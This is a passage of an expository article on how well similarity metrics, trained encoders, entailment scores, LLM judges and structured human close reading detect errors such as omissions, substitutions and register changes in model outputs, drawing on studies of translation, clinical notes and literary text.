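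The second phase is to design the measurement so that it depends less on the unwanted properties. One proposal is to score a text, have a language model rewrite it to remove only the property of interest, and subtract the rewrite's score from the original's. If topic and style contribute equally to both scores, their effects cancel. The difficulty is that someone must check that the rewrite changed nothing else.

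The third phase is a set of tests. The questions below apply them to a score meant to measure translation accuracy.

| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Stability | Does repeating the measurement give a similar score? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score rise with expert ratings of accuracy? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score distinguish accuracy from length, style and shared wording? |
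| Incremental validity | Does the score predict accuracy better than a word count or another simple measure? |
| Known groups | Does the score separate translations that experts already know to be accurate or inaccurate? |
| Criterion validity | Does the score predict an outcome that matters, such as whether readers make mistakes? |

Correlation with human ratings is mainly evidence of convergent validity. In the warranty study, BERTScore agreed with people no better than weighted word counts did, so its favourable correlation is little evidence that it improved on a much simpler method. Frias's matched pairs of instructions test discriminant validity.

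Li and colleagues also reviewed papers published between 2021 and 2025, and report that researchers have used nearly identical similarity formulas to measure different, sometimes contradictory properties. Two contradictory interpretations of the same number can't both be right, and a test of discriminant validity might have shown which, if either, was.

The protocol's designers propose it as a starting point, not a final standard. A score could pass all six tests and still miss a rare, serious error, because most of the tests summarise results across many texts. An evaluator who cares about such errors would have to include examples of them among the known groups.

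### Is a rough score good enough for ranking systems?

Developers often reply that they don't need a metric to judge every output correctly. They only want to know which of two models is better, and averaging over many outputs cancels random errors.

In the German law study, BERTScore agreed with the judge more closely on the ranking of models than on individual solutions. For the new cases, its correlation with the judge was only 0.48 on individual solutions, but its ranking of the twelve models had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the judge's ranking. On 581 published exam cases, the rank correlation was 0.97, the highest of any metric.

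Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose model A is truly better than model B by 2 points, and each output's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. For simplicity, assume that all outputs from the same model are equally good.

| Outputs per model | Chance that A has the higher average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 581 | More than 99.9% |

But averaging removes only errors that vary at random from one output to the next. Suppose the metric also scores B 3 points too high on every output because B's style resembles the references. With 581 outputs per model, B now has the higher average about 96% of the time, even though A is better, and adding more outputs would raise that percentage.

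Comparisons between different kinds of writers are especially vulnerable to this. Nagl and colleagues also collected 155 solutions that people had written with AI help. The judge scored these 65.7 points on average, compared with 37.8 for the model Llama 4. The average embedding similarity was 0.761 for the co-written solutions and 0.776 for Llama 4. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the embedding scores did not reflect the judge's gap of almost 28 points. ROUGE ranked the two in the right order, with 0.186 for the co-written solutions and 0.143 for Llama 4.

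Even BERTScore's 0.97 is partly due to many of the twelve models being far apart in quality. The judge's average scores for them on the published cases ranged from 35.9 to 61.8. According to Nagl and colleagues, a ranking based on a good similarity metric would have broadly the same top and bottom groups as the judge's ranking but would differ in the middle. A developer comparing two versions of the same model is usually looking at a small difference, like those between the middle models.

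The reply therefore holds when there are many outputs per model, the models differ substantially in quality, and the metric doesn't systematically favour one model's style or length. It also requires that nobody has used the metric to train the models or select their outputs. Such use made COMET's weakness with numbers so harmful in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment. A developer can check these conditions by having people grade a sample from each model and comparing their ranking of the models with the metric's, but must repeat the check when the models change substantially.

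Finally, for the scores to agree with human judgement, the question has to be about averages. On translations of Galen's drug recipes, BERTScore ranked the three models in the same order as the experts, with averages of 0.891 for GPT-5, 0.897 for Claude and 0.899 for Gemini. This is weak support, because a random ranking of three models would match the experts' one time in six. More seriously, the averages don't show that GPT-5 had both the most translations in the experts' top category, at 40%, and the most failures, at 50%. Someone choosing a model to translate medical texts would want to know that, and couldn't learn it from a 0.008 difference in BERTScore.

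## Can better embeddings or LLM judges close the gap?

Developers have tried three main fixes: training an encoder on the changes it tends to miss, replacing similarity with a test of whether one text implies the other, and asking a language model to grade the output.

### Training an encoder to notice altered facts

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built 83,263 sets of three texts to teach an encoder which differences matter. Each set contains an original passage, such as part of a Wikipedia article or a scientific abstract. A language model wrote the other two texts, a faithful rewrite in a different style and a near-copy with one altered fact. In one set, the original describes particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy changes "magnesium" to "beryllium", while the rewrite keeps magnesium but rewords almost everything else.

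Training rewards the encoder for placing the original *A* closer to the faithful rewrite *P* than to the altered copy. The loss for each set is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(A,P)/0.05}}{\sum_{D} e^{\cos(A,D)/0.05}}$$

where *D* runs over the rewrite, the altered copy and the texts from other sets in the same batch. The fraction is the rewrite's share of the total, after the exponential has magnified small differences in cosine. If the rewrite and the altered copy were the only candidates, the untrained encoder's average cosines would give the rewrite a share of about 4%. Training tries to raise that share.

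| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the faithful rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Average cosine with the altered copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Sets in which the rewrite scored higher | 0.4% | 29.4% |
| Accuracy: entailment, contradiction or neutral | 71% | 53% |
| Accuracy: entailment or contradiction | 87% | 70% |
| Correlation with expert ratings of summaries' factual consistency | 0.21 | 0.02 |

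After training, the faithful rewrites had a higher average cosine than the altered copies, but the altered copy scored higher in 71% of the sets. This happened because the margins were uneven. If the altered copy led by an average of 0.01 in those sets, the rewrite must have led by about 0.14 in the others. The encoder probably became very sensitive to some alterations and only weakly sensitive to most.

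The test is harsh, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. Few real outputs restate a text at five times its length. The encoder may also have learned to favour wordy texts, although longer rewrites had no advantage over shorter ones. Adeola didn't have people check the generated texts, so some of the "faithful" rewrites may contain errors.

The training also made the encoder worse at other tasks. The accuracy figures in the table come from a simple classifier that used the embeddings of two sentences to decide whether the first implied the second. Adeola attributes the drop in accuracy to how the training treats missing information. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" implies "A person is reaching up", but the second sentence leaves out the shirt, and the encoder has learned to count that omission as a difference.

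The same tendency lowers the scores of good summaries. Experts gave full marks for consistency to a summary of an article about the footballer Yoshinori Muto, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after training. This sensitivity might be useful for checking a contract translation, which should leave nothing out. But the trained encoder isn't reliably stricter. Another summary, of an article about Liverpool football club, repeated the article's names but made false claims about one of the players, and its similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

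### Training on word order and negation

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, by researchers at the database company Redis, tests a related repair on four encoders. The researchers trained one version of each encoder on ordinary search data and another on a mixture of that data and near misses. The near misses were sentences with a changed negation, spatial relation or assignment of roles, such as "the man bit the dog" in place of "the dog bit the man".

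The second version gave clearly lower similarity scores to negated and spatially reversed sentences, but the improvement was less clear for swapped roles. Search quality on other datasets fell by 8% to 9% for the three smaller encoders and by 40% for the largest. Both versions were trained for the same length of time, so the second may have had less training on ordinary searches, which could explain part of the fall.

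The paper also offers a theoretical explanation, adapted from work on encoders that match images with captions. A search encoder has to place a sentence near other texts about the same things, and the easiest way is to make the sentence's embedding roughly the sum of the embeddings of its parts. But a sum doesn't depend on order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get roughly the same embedding. The argument implies that no fixed margin will separate every near miss from every paraphrase, although an encoder may still separate many of them.

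Someone who uses an encoder only for grading may not care about search quality. Their more serious problem is that the encoder's sensitivity improved only partially.

The paper recommends using embeddings to find candidates and a separate verifier to accept or reject them. The verifier receives a table of the cosine similarities between every token of one text and every token of the other. One option, MaxSim, keeps only the best match for each token, much as BERTScore's recall does. MaxSim ranked search results well but gave near misses almost the same scores as identical texts. A small neural network trained on the whole table gave near misses much lower scores, since it could use the pattern of matches as well as their strength.

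That test used the same three kinds of near misses as the training data. The reported scores also cover only near misses, so they don't show how many faithful paraphrases the network would reject.

### Asking whether one text implies the other

Similarity is symmetric, but implication has a direction. A natural language inference model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Chen and Eger turned such models into metrics. For translation, their score is

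$$\frac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{reference implies candidate}) + P(\text{candidate implies reference})\right]$$

On their tests of errors in meaning, this score was higher for the true paraphrase 92% of the time, compared with 61% for BERTScore and 80% for BLEURT. In the earlier example that BERTScore got wrong, where George W. Bush became "she", one of the inference metrics gave the wrong candidate 0.000 and the paraphrase 0.951.

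The two directions can also help identify what went wrong. Here is how an ideal inference model would treat three outputs for a leaflet that warns against giving a drug to patients with kidney disease or children under two:

| Output | Source implies output | Output implies source |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the children (erasure) | Yes | No |
| Says liver instead of kidney (substitution) | No | No |
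| Gives both warnings in slang (register distortion) | Yes | Yes |

Register distortion passes the inference test in both directions, whether the source implies the output and whether the output implies the source. Erasure fails only in the second direction, which is an unfair test for summaries because a good summary doesn't imply everything in its source. Chen and Eger therefore used only the first direction when they compared summaries with their sources. That choice is reasonable, but it means that even a perfect inference model would miss an omission.

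Real inference models have further weaknesses. For individual translated sentences, the inference metrics correlated at about 0.45 with human ratings, compared with 0.62 for BERTScore. They mostly did no better than chance on errors in spelling, grammar and word order, and they did poorly when the two texts were in different languages. The models were also trained mainly on short sentences, which prepares them poorly for checking a long document. These results date from 2022 and newer models may do better, but Frias found in 2026 that an entailment model didn't fix a similarity gate on separately written instructions.

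Chen and Eger also combined the two approaches. Giving the inference score a weight of 0.2 and BERTScore a weight of 0.8 improved both the correlation with human ratings and the accuracy on the constructed tests. This helps with ranking, but a pass/fail check based on the combined score can still accept wrong outputs. For example, a wrong output with a rescaled BERTScore of 0.95 and an inference score of 0 gets a combined score of 0.76, which passes a threshold of 0.7. A separate rule that rejects any output with a very low inference score would catch it, but would also reject good outputs that the inference model scores very low by mistake.

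Anschütz and colleagues took a narrower approach by training metrics on negation. They collected 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases, and added translations with human ratings. They trained the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 on this collection. The table shows the penalties for errors in the DEMETR translations before and after training.

| Error in the candidate | Before | After |
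|---|---|---|
| Claim negated | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gender changed | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The penalty for negation more than quadrupled, but the penalty for a wrong number remained very small, and the penalty for a wrong name fell by two thirds. The encoder's score fell from 43.1 to 36.1 on search tasks and rose from 65.1 to 70.8 on classification. Training an encoder on one kind of error evidently doesn't teach it to detect errors in general.

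### LLM judges and statistics answers

An LLM judge can follow written instructions about what counts as an error, which gives it an advantage over a formula that doesn't account for the task. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) tested LLM judges on answers to 50 statistics questions. Each judge received the question, a correct solution, a model's answer and a marking scheme like the one the human markers used.

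The researchers compared the scores with the human marks using Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.30 and 0.54 for the three judges, 0.08 for sentence embeddings and 0.02 for BERTScore. One judge gave high marks to an answer of 3/8 where the correct solution had 0.375.

However, the judges were too lenient with wrong answers. One question concerned a gambler who starts with $50, wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 is 50/200, or 0.25. One model used the wrong method and got about 0.05. The DeepSeek judge was given the correct solution but still gave this answer 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning. DeepSeek's own answers received the highest average mark, but it was the worst of the three judges,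 so a model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at grading it.

All three judges were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models might be less lenient, but an evaluator would still need human marks to find out.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Developers sometimes test a judge by checking whether it scores the same output consistently over several runs. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared this consistency with how closely the judge agreed with people. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

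| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The more consistent judge agreed less with people. The human scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average, so disagreement among the people doesn't explain the result. The two judges' scores also correlated more with each other (0.53) than with the human scores, so agreement between judges can also be misleading.

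This small study tested old judges on answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the correlations shouldn't be taken as typical of judges in 2026. The distinction still applies to stronger judges, because a judge that overlooks missing allergies may do so every time.

### Building a reliable test for omissions

Fox and colleagues tested whether judges can detect omissions in clinical notes. Their study provides the most detailed evidence on this question, but they work for Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and they designed the method they recommend. They have released the test notes, the prompts and the judges' verdicts.

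To test for omissions, they first needed notes known to be complete. But all 98 of the clinician-written notes they checked had material discrepancies. The notes came from two public collections of simulated consultations, and averaged 10.7 discrepancies with the transcript in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In one consultation, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the note.

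The 100% figure partly reflects the procedure. A single model did the audit under strict rules, and the clinicians in one collection had deliberately written brief notes. But the number of discrepancies is a serious problem for anyone who uses such notes as references.

Fox and colleagues therefore used the transcripts as the standard. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, other models checked the list, and the researchers used it to repair the note. On consultations the researchers had written themselves, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. They then made a copy of each repaired note with one planted error. The final set has 500 pairs of notes. In 298 of them the copy omits a fact, and in 202 it adds or alters one.

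They also needed to grade how much each omission mattered. Without written guidance, two models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Here kappa was only 0.18, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then wrote a rubric with three grades for missing facts. A missing fact is critical if its absence could change what a clinician does or create a safety risk, supporting if its absence only weakens the record, and peripheral if its absence has no plausible clinical consequence.

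With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.66. That comparison also changed the models and the facts they graded, so the rubric may not account for all of the increase. With a design closer to the original, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement. These figures measure agreement between models, not clinicians. In a small check, an independent clinician's grades matched the existing ones for nine of 12 errors and differed by one grade for the other three.

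### Judges notice what is there better than what is missing

The study compared eight judge designs, which combined three choices:

- The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It answered once or eight times.

*Paired discrimination* measures how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin, with ties counting as half:

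$$\text{paired discrimination} = \frac{\text{pairs with the flawed note lower} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

One design scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. With ties counted as half, its paired discrimination was 0.585 (0.27 + 0.63/2), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. For omissions, even the best design was closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

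Real use is harder still, because there is no clean version of the note to compare it with. Paired notes share their length, style and subject, so a difference in score must come from the planted error or from chance. With a single note, a score of 8 could mean an allergy is missing or the note is complete but badly organised. The design with the best paired result flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of clean notes.

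Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge finds invented statements more easily than omissions because an omission leaves no words to point to. They cite *AbsenceBench* (2025), which gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models were good at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Marking the places where text had been removed helped considerably, but an evaluator can't add those markers without already knowing what is missing.

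The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked three models to correct lists of acceptable answers. The models found 71% to 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had added. The two smaller models restored only 10% to 15% of the correct entries the researchers had removed. The largest restored 37.5%, but also added more than five unsupported entries to each list that was already correct.

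Changing the instructions helped little. One of Composo's own judges had a prompt stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line slightly reduced detection, while telling the judge to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, with false alarms on 12.1% of the clean notes. Automatic prompt optimisation improved results on the notes used to select the prompt, but not on new notes. Asking a judge eight times instead of once made only a small difference.

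The result is limited because all eight designs used the same GPT-family model, which answered without reasoning first. When the model could reason before answering, one design's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model with a simple scoring prompt flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with omissions and only 1% to 4% of clean notes, so single-note detection depends on the model. Like the GPT-family model, Gemini was much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

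### Listing the facts first

The researchers got better results by replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with many specific ones. Their main method works in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. A typical list has about 39 facts.
2. A second check removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest with the rubric.
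3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step avoids the averaging problem that affects similarity scores. On average, 95.3% of facts were present in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission, so a threshold on that share separated them poorly. On one subset of the notes, thresholding the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts and at the same false alarm rate.

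The second method puts the whole procedure into one prompt, which tells the model to list the facts before checking them. An automatic search produced this prompt by repeatedly rewriting a judge's instructions. The prompt worked only when the model had room to reason. The software flags a note if at least two of three runs score it below 10 out of 10.

| | Four-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
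| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, roughly the rate in the earlier studies of AI scribes. The four-step method would catch about 37 of them, miss 113 and wrongly flag 23 complete notes. The single prompt would catch about 55, miss 95 and wrongly flag 53. Both are useful for finding notes to check, but an unflagged note could easily have an omission.

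Giving the judge a list of facts explains only part of the improvement. With the list, a judge that still produced one overall score improved from 0.57 to 0.63 in paired discrimination on omissions. A version of the method that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

One objection is that the method resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. The researchers reply that a simpler method, with different prompts and another model listing the facts, had almost the same paired discrimination. They also selected ten notes on which the four-step method and the best of the eight designs disagreed. A physician who didn't know which judge had given which verdict agreed with the four-step method on all ten. However, the physician was one of the study's authors, so independent confirmation is still needed.

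The rates also changed on real notes from three commercial AI scribes. The four-step method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier check had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions the earlier check missed. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold using its own notes.

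Checking a list of required facts also makes it easier to overlook invented ones, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any required fact. Scored by the share of facts present, the four-step method reached a paired discrimination of only 0.66 on added or altered content, while the single prompt reached 0.98. The four-step method needs a second judge to check what the note adds. Neither method tests for register distortion in general. A list of facts can record that a doctor only suspected a diagnosis, but it isn't suited to recording a change in politeness or dialect.

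### When the fact survives elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but appeared elsewhere. For example, the examination section may omit a finding that the doctor's conclusions still mention. Of the 57 test notes with this kind of omission, the four-step method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about the same rate at which it wrongly flagged clean notes.

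In 55 of the 61 such notes in the full set, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading, so a clinician who looked only in the expected section would miss it. Fox and colleagues make this point in reply to the argument that the methods are right to pass these notes because the fact is still there. But in 37 of the 61, the fact was still in the assessment or plan, where a clinician reading the whole note would probably see it.

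The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, checking each section of the note separately. This would show where a finding still appears, but someone would have to decide whether putting it in the wrong section is a harmless layout difference or amounts to erasing it. That depends on which parts of the note the next clinician will read.

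## What is structured close reading, and how reliable is it?

*Structured close reading* is a way to collect judgements such as whether a misplaced finding matters. Readers follow a written procedure to compare each output with its source, and they record the location, type and severity of every failure they find.

### From poems to model outputs

Close reading took shape among literary critics in the 1920s. Languagehat's *Close Reading* quotes a magazine review by Dan Sinykin that describes an experiment by the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards. Richards gave students poems without the poets' names and asked for annotations. Many otherwise talented students misunderstood the poems. Richards and other critics responded by teaching students to argue from the details of a text.

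The book under review, by the scholar John Guillory, defines close reading as showing the work of reading. The critic quotes the text and explains how it leads to an interpretation. Sinykin objects that a finished close reading doesn't accurately record that work, because the critic selects and arranges the evidence to persuade.

An evaluator who picks only the telling details can make almost any model look bad, though such selection may be fine in a literary essay. Structured close reading removes much of this freedom by having readers decide what to check before they see the output and record what it got right as well as what it got wrong. Someone else can then repeat the reading and compare the results.

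A close reader of a poem treats every word as the poet's choice. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for reading different models' outputs side by side, says people can read generated text this way too, but recommends also considering how it was generated. The same prompt might have produced different words, so a careful reading of one output can establish that it failed, but not how often the model fails.

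### Marking errors, coding themes and rating passages

The most developed procedure comes from translation. Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in 2014. A reader highlights the faulty words, assigns the error to a category such as omission, mistranslation or register, and grades its severity. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, give the standard weights:

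$$\text{penalty} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors} + 0.1 \times \text{punctuation errors}$$

Error Span Annotation, a simpler scheme from 2024, keeps the highlighting and the severity grades but drops the detailed categories. The reader gives the overall score directly.

Highlighting is useful because it can reveal errors that a reader's overall rating hides. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to assess AI summaries of their own unpublished stories. The writers first rated each summary, and most then went back and highlighted errors. Summaries with the top faithfulness rating, which meant that everything in them was correct, averaged 0.89 highlighted faithfulness errors. The models date from 2023, but the inconsistency was in the writers' ratings. BERTScore's correlation with those ratings averaged only 0.26 across four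 qualities.

Highlighting works less well for erasure. The writers could mark a summary as vague but had no way to mark a subplot it had left out. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as poorly suited to omissions and overall style, and recommends combining it with other methods. One remedy is to let readers highlight the source as well as the output, as Almaghout and colleagues did.

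Qualitative coding starts without fixed categories. Researchers label passages with short phrases and then group the labels into themes. This can reveal a kind of failure nobody expected, but two teams may arrive at different themes.

A third option is to ask experts fixed questions about selected passages, such as whether a phrase makes sense in its context. The fixed questions make the answers easy to compare, but the choice of passages also determines what the experts will overlook.

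### A reading in seven steps

The procedure below combines error marking with a list of required facts, similar to the list models use in the fact-by-fact check. It is an illustration and has no reliability figures of its own.

1. Write down what the output is for. Read the source before the output, and list everything the output must keep.
2. Check each item on the list. Record whether the output keeps it, changes it or leaves it out.
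3. Go through the output sentence by sentence, and highlight anything the source doesn't support.
4. Compare the register. Highlight any change in politeness, dialect, tone or certainty that the task didn't allow, and note changes that affect the whole text.
5. Grade each failure as critical if it could lead to serious harm, major if it misleads the reader about something important, and minor otherwise.
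6. Have a second reader repeat steps 1 to 5 without seeing the first reader's notes, the name of the model or any automatic scores.
7. Calculate how far the readers agree before they discuss their differences, and keep both sets of notes.

Reading the source first matters because a fluent output can influence what a reader thinks is important in the source. Steps 2 and 3 work in opposite directions because a reader finds missing content by starting from the source and invented content by starting from the output.

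Suppose a hospital asks a model to shorten this letter while keeping every instruction and the polite tone:

> Your knee operation is on 14 May. Please do not eat after midnight. You may drink water until 6 am. Keep taking your heart tablets, but stop your blood thinner three days before. The operation may ease your pain, but we cannot promise this.

The model writes:

> Your knee operation is on 14 May. No food after midnight. You may drink water until 8 am. Keep taking your heart tablets. The operation will ease your pain.

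Of the output's 29 words, 25 match words in the letter, so its ROUGE-1 precision against the source is 0.86. The first reader's record looks like this:

| What the output must keep | What it does | Failure | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation on 14 May | Keeps it | None | |
| Polite request not to eat after midnight | "No food after midnight" | Register distortion | Minor |
| Water until 6 am | "8 am" | Substitution | Critical |
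| Keep taking heart tablets | Keeps it | None | |
| Stop blood thinner three days before | Leaves it out | Erasure | Critical |
| Less pain is possible but not certain | "will ease" | Register distortion | Major |

The second reader marks the same failures except the blunt wording about food, which seems acceptable in a short note. We can measure their agreement with F1, which here is twice the number of shared failures divided by the total number the two readers marked: 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.86. The hospital can also see what they disagreed about and decide whether "please" matters.

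A penalty score hides this detail. If we count the two critical failures as major, the formula above gives 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16, the same as for a letter with 16 blunt phrases and no dangerous instructions. The total may help compare models, but as with the missing allergy, the hospital also needs a rule that rejects any letter with a critical failure.

### Counting shared concepts

Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, turned qualitative coding into a score called the Inductive Conceptual Rating (ICR). The method has four steps:

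1. Researchers read and code the source texts, then summarise the themes they find.
2. They list the concepts in their own summary and, separately, those in a model's summary.
3. They compare the two lists.
4. They calculate

$$\text{ICR} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + TN + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of concepts in both summaries, *FP* the number only in the model's summary, *FN* the number only in the researchers' summary, and *TN* the number of irrelevant concepts that the model correctly left out.

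Perez and colleagues tested two models from 2024, Sonnet 3.5 and Nova Pro, on survey comments about work. Each summary had to contain exactly three themes.

| Number of comments | Researchers' ICR | Sonnet 3.5 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

With 100 comments, Sonnet's summary scored higher than the researchers' own summary on both cosine similarity (0.89) and BERTScore F1 (0.91), but its ICR was only 0.35.

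The scales being contrasted aren't comparable. Both worked examples in the paper have no true negatives, which makes sense because there is no limit to the number of irrelevant concepts a summary correctly leaves out. Without true negatives, the formula reduces to the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both summaries, which is the Jaccard index again, applied to concepts instead of words.

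The Jaccard index is a stricter measure than F1. In one example, a model states three of the researchers' four concepts and adds a false one. Its precision and recall are both 0.75, but its ICR is 3/5, or 0.6. A Jaccard index of *J* corresponds to an F1 of 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so if Sonnet's score also had no true negatives, its 0.35 corresponds to an F1 of 0.52, which is higher but still poor.

The comparison is also biased towards the researchers, whose summary was bound to score well because it came from the same analysis that defined the right answer. A model that had to choose three themes from 100 comments might have made a different but reasonable choice. The study needed a second team of researchers to summarise the same comments independently. If that team had scored 0.5 against the first, Sonnet's 0.35 would look much less alarming.

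Perez and colleagues also suggest that the models did better with more comments. Nova Pro scored highest on the largest set, but Sonnet scored highest on the smallest. With one representative summary per model and set, the pattern could easily be chance. Their results better support the finding that a summary can score well on similarity while sharing few concepts with a careful human reading.

### Professional writers and unusual wording

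*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used close reading to test n-gram novelty, which some researchers treat as a measure of creativity. N-gram novelty measures how rarely a text's word sequences occur in a huge collection of other texts.

In the study, 26 professional writers read passages of about 400 words, half taken from published fiction and half written by AI models. Software highlighted roughly half of the expressions in each passage. For each highlighted expression, the writers said whether it made sense by itself, whether it made sense in context, and whether it seemed original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions, and the writers had to explain why they found it original.

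The study collected 8,618 of these annotations. Annotators were more likely to judge expressions creative when their n-gram novelty was higher, but they still judged expressions in the most novel quarter not creative about 91% of the time. In one passage by GPT-5, someone says blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording was new but didn't make sense in context.

The 91% is weaker evidence against the metric than it seems, because the writers found only about 7% of all the highlighted expressions original, so most expressions in any group would fail the test. A more useful result is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, so someone using the metric to find creative writing would miss many of them.

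Saakyan and colleagues report agreement between writers as a *free-marginal kappa* of 0.78 for originality and 0.72 for making sense in context. This statistic uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but fixes chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question, so 0.78 means that two writers agreed 89% of the time. But if each had marked a random 7% of expressions as original, they would still have agreed 87% of the time, a kappa of 0.74, because both would have left most expressions unmarked. The researchers chose this statistic because the usual ones are unreliable when one answer is rare, but 0.78 is still weak evidence that the writers found the same expressions original.

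Serious failures are usually rare, so two readers could agree on most passages even if they never found the same failure. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores the passages that both readers left unmarked.

### Simpler schemes and more experienced readers

In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025) compare reading procedures on LITEVAL-CORPUS, which contains 188 literary paragraphs and 2,188 translations of them by published human translators and nine machine systems. Students marked errors with MQM and rated quality from 0 to 6. On a sample, they also picked the best and worst of four or five translations. Professional translators rated some of the same material on the same 0 to 6 scale.

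The table gives the share of paragraphs for which each procedure put the human translation ahead of the leading machine systems.

| Readers and procedure | Human translation ahead |
|---|---|
| Students, MQM | 42.7% |
| Students, rating scale | 42.5% |
| Students, best and worst | 82.1% |
| Professionals, rating scale | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, MQM-style marking | 9.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that complicated schemes work less well and that expertise helps. MQM is demanding for students, and it can't be used to credit a beautiful sentence. No errors were marked in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, although they fell short of the human versions in wording or style. Professional translators also objected to counting errors, because they sometimes omit or change something deliberately to improve the translation.

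These percentages depend on the assumption that the human translation is better. That is plausible for published literary translations, but it is also what the readers were supposed to judge. The procedures also handle ties differently. Two translations can get the same MQM score, which counts against the human one, while a reader asked for the best translation has to pick one. Only four professionals took part, and they covered three of the four language pairs.

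Using MQM, the students also scored the human translation above the weaker systems 91% of the time, so the scheme worked when the differences in quality were large. It had difficulty with the leading systems. Similarly, the automatic metrics did better when some outputs were terrible.

Asking readers to pick the best and worst versions seems a good way to rank strong literary translations, but it would work poorly for checking the hospital letter. A reader could correctly pick the better of two versions without recording that both left out the blood thinner.

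### How far do readers agree?

Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, each with three independent human readings. They also gave the instructions to four language models. A mark counted as shared if the two highlighted passages overlapped and, for the severity and category rows, had the same label.

| F1 on marked errors | Two people | A person and the best model for that row |
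|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Register | 0.00 | 0.02 |

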